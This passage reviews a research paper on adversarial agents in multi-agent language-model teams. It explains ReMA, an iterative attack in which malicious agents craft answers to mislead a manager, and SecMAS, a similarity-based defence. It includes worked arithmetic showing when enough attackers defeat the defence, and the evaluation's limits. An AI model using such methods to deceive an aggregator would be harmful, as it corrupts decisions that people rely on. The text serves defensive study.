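Language-model agents often work in a different kind of team, where several agents answer the same question and a manager combines their answers. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, study attackers who control some of these agents. The attackers write answers designed to mislead the manager, without altering anyone's observations.

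In their attack, ReMA, one language model drafts malicious answers, a stand-in for the manager combines them with honest ones, and another model judges the result and suggests improvements. The attacker repeats this for up to 15 rounds. An attacker who lacks information about the real team fills the gaps with substitutes:

| What the attacker doesn't know | Stand-in |
|---|---|
| The honest agents' answers | Eight answers from the attacker's own agents |
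| How the manager combines answers | A rule picked at random from six, with a new pick every three rounds |
| Which model the manager uses | Three models picked at random from six |

These are all ready-made substitutes that the attacker hopes will behave like the real agents. They aren't proxies, because the attacker doesn't train them to imitate those agents. The closest precedent is the early Atari attack, which used a separately trained agent.

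The substitutes also come from the same lists as the real components. If the manager's model is equally likely to be any of the six, the attacker's three substitutes include it half the time. The tests therefore don't show how well the attack would work against a manager quite unlike all the substitutes.

The defence, SecMAS, selects the answer closest in meaning to the others. It turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, then scores the answer by adding up its cosine similarities to its nearest neighbours. In a group of m agents with at most f attackers, it uses m − f − 2 neighbours, which is six for ten agents and two attackers.

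Suppose honest answers have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.5 to malicious ones, and the attackers all give the same answer. An honest answer scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 and a malicious one scores 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, so the manager selects an honest answer. With five attackers and the same settings, an honest answer would score 4.6 and a malicious one 5.0, so the manager would select a malicious answer.

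Wang and colleagues tested 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. In each task, two of the ten agents in one group were malicious. ReMA succeeded in up to 100% of tasks against older rules for combining answers when the attacker knew everything. When the attacker had only stand-ins and the manager summarised the answers, ReMA still produced a wrong solution in 61% of the news tasks and the attacker's chosen solution in 49%. SecMAS reduced the attack's success to nearly zero, even when the attacker knew the defence and optimised the answers against it. When there was no attack, the team performed about as well with SecMAS as with the older rules.

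SecMAS was configured with the true number of attackers, two, which an operator wouldn't normally know. The evaluation also relied heavily on one model, GPT-5.6-Sol, which wrote the tasks and their correct answers, drafted and criticised the malicious responses, and judged whether the attack had succeeded. Another model did check the correct answers.

Unlike the path-finding recipe, SecMAS has a guarantee for the rule that the team actually uses, but the guarantee depends on how good the honest answers are. For ten agents and two attackers, it ensures a similarity above 0.5 to the correct answer with 95% probability only if each honest answer has a similarity above about 0.95 with 99.5% probability. Even an answer with high similarity can be wrong, since two answers that differ in a single number may have nearly identical vectors.

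SecMAS depends on redundancy, which a StarCraft team doesn't have. When ten agents answer the same question, they ought to agree, so a manager can ignore one that disagrees. But marines in different positions often ought to do different things, so a marine that acts differently from the others may be the only one acting correctly.
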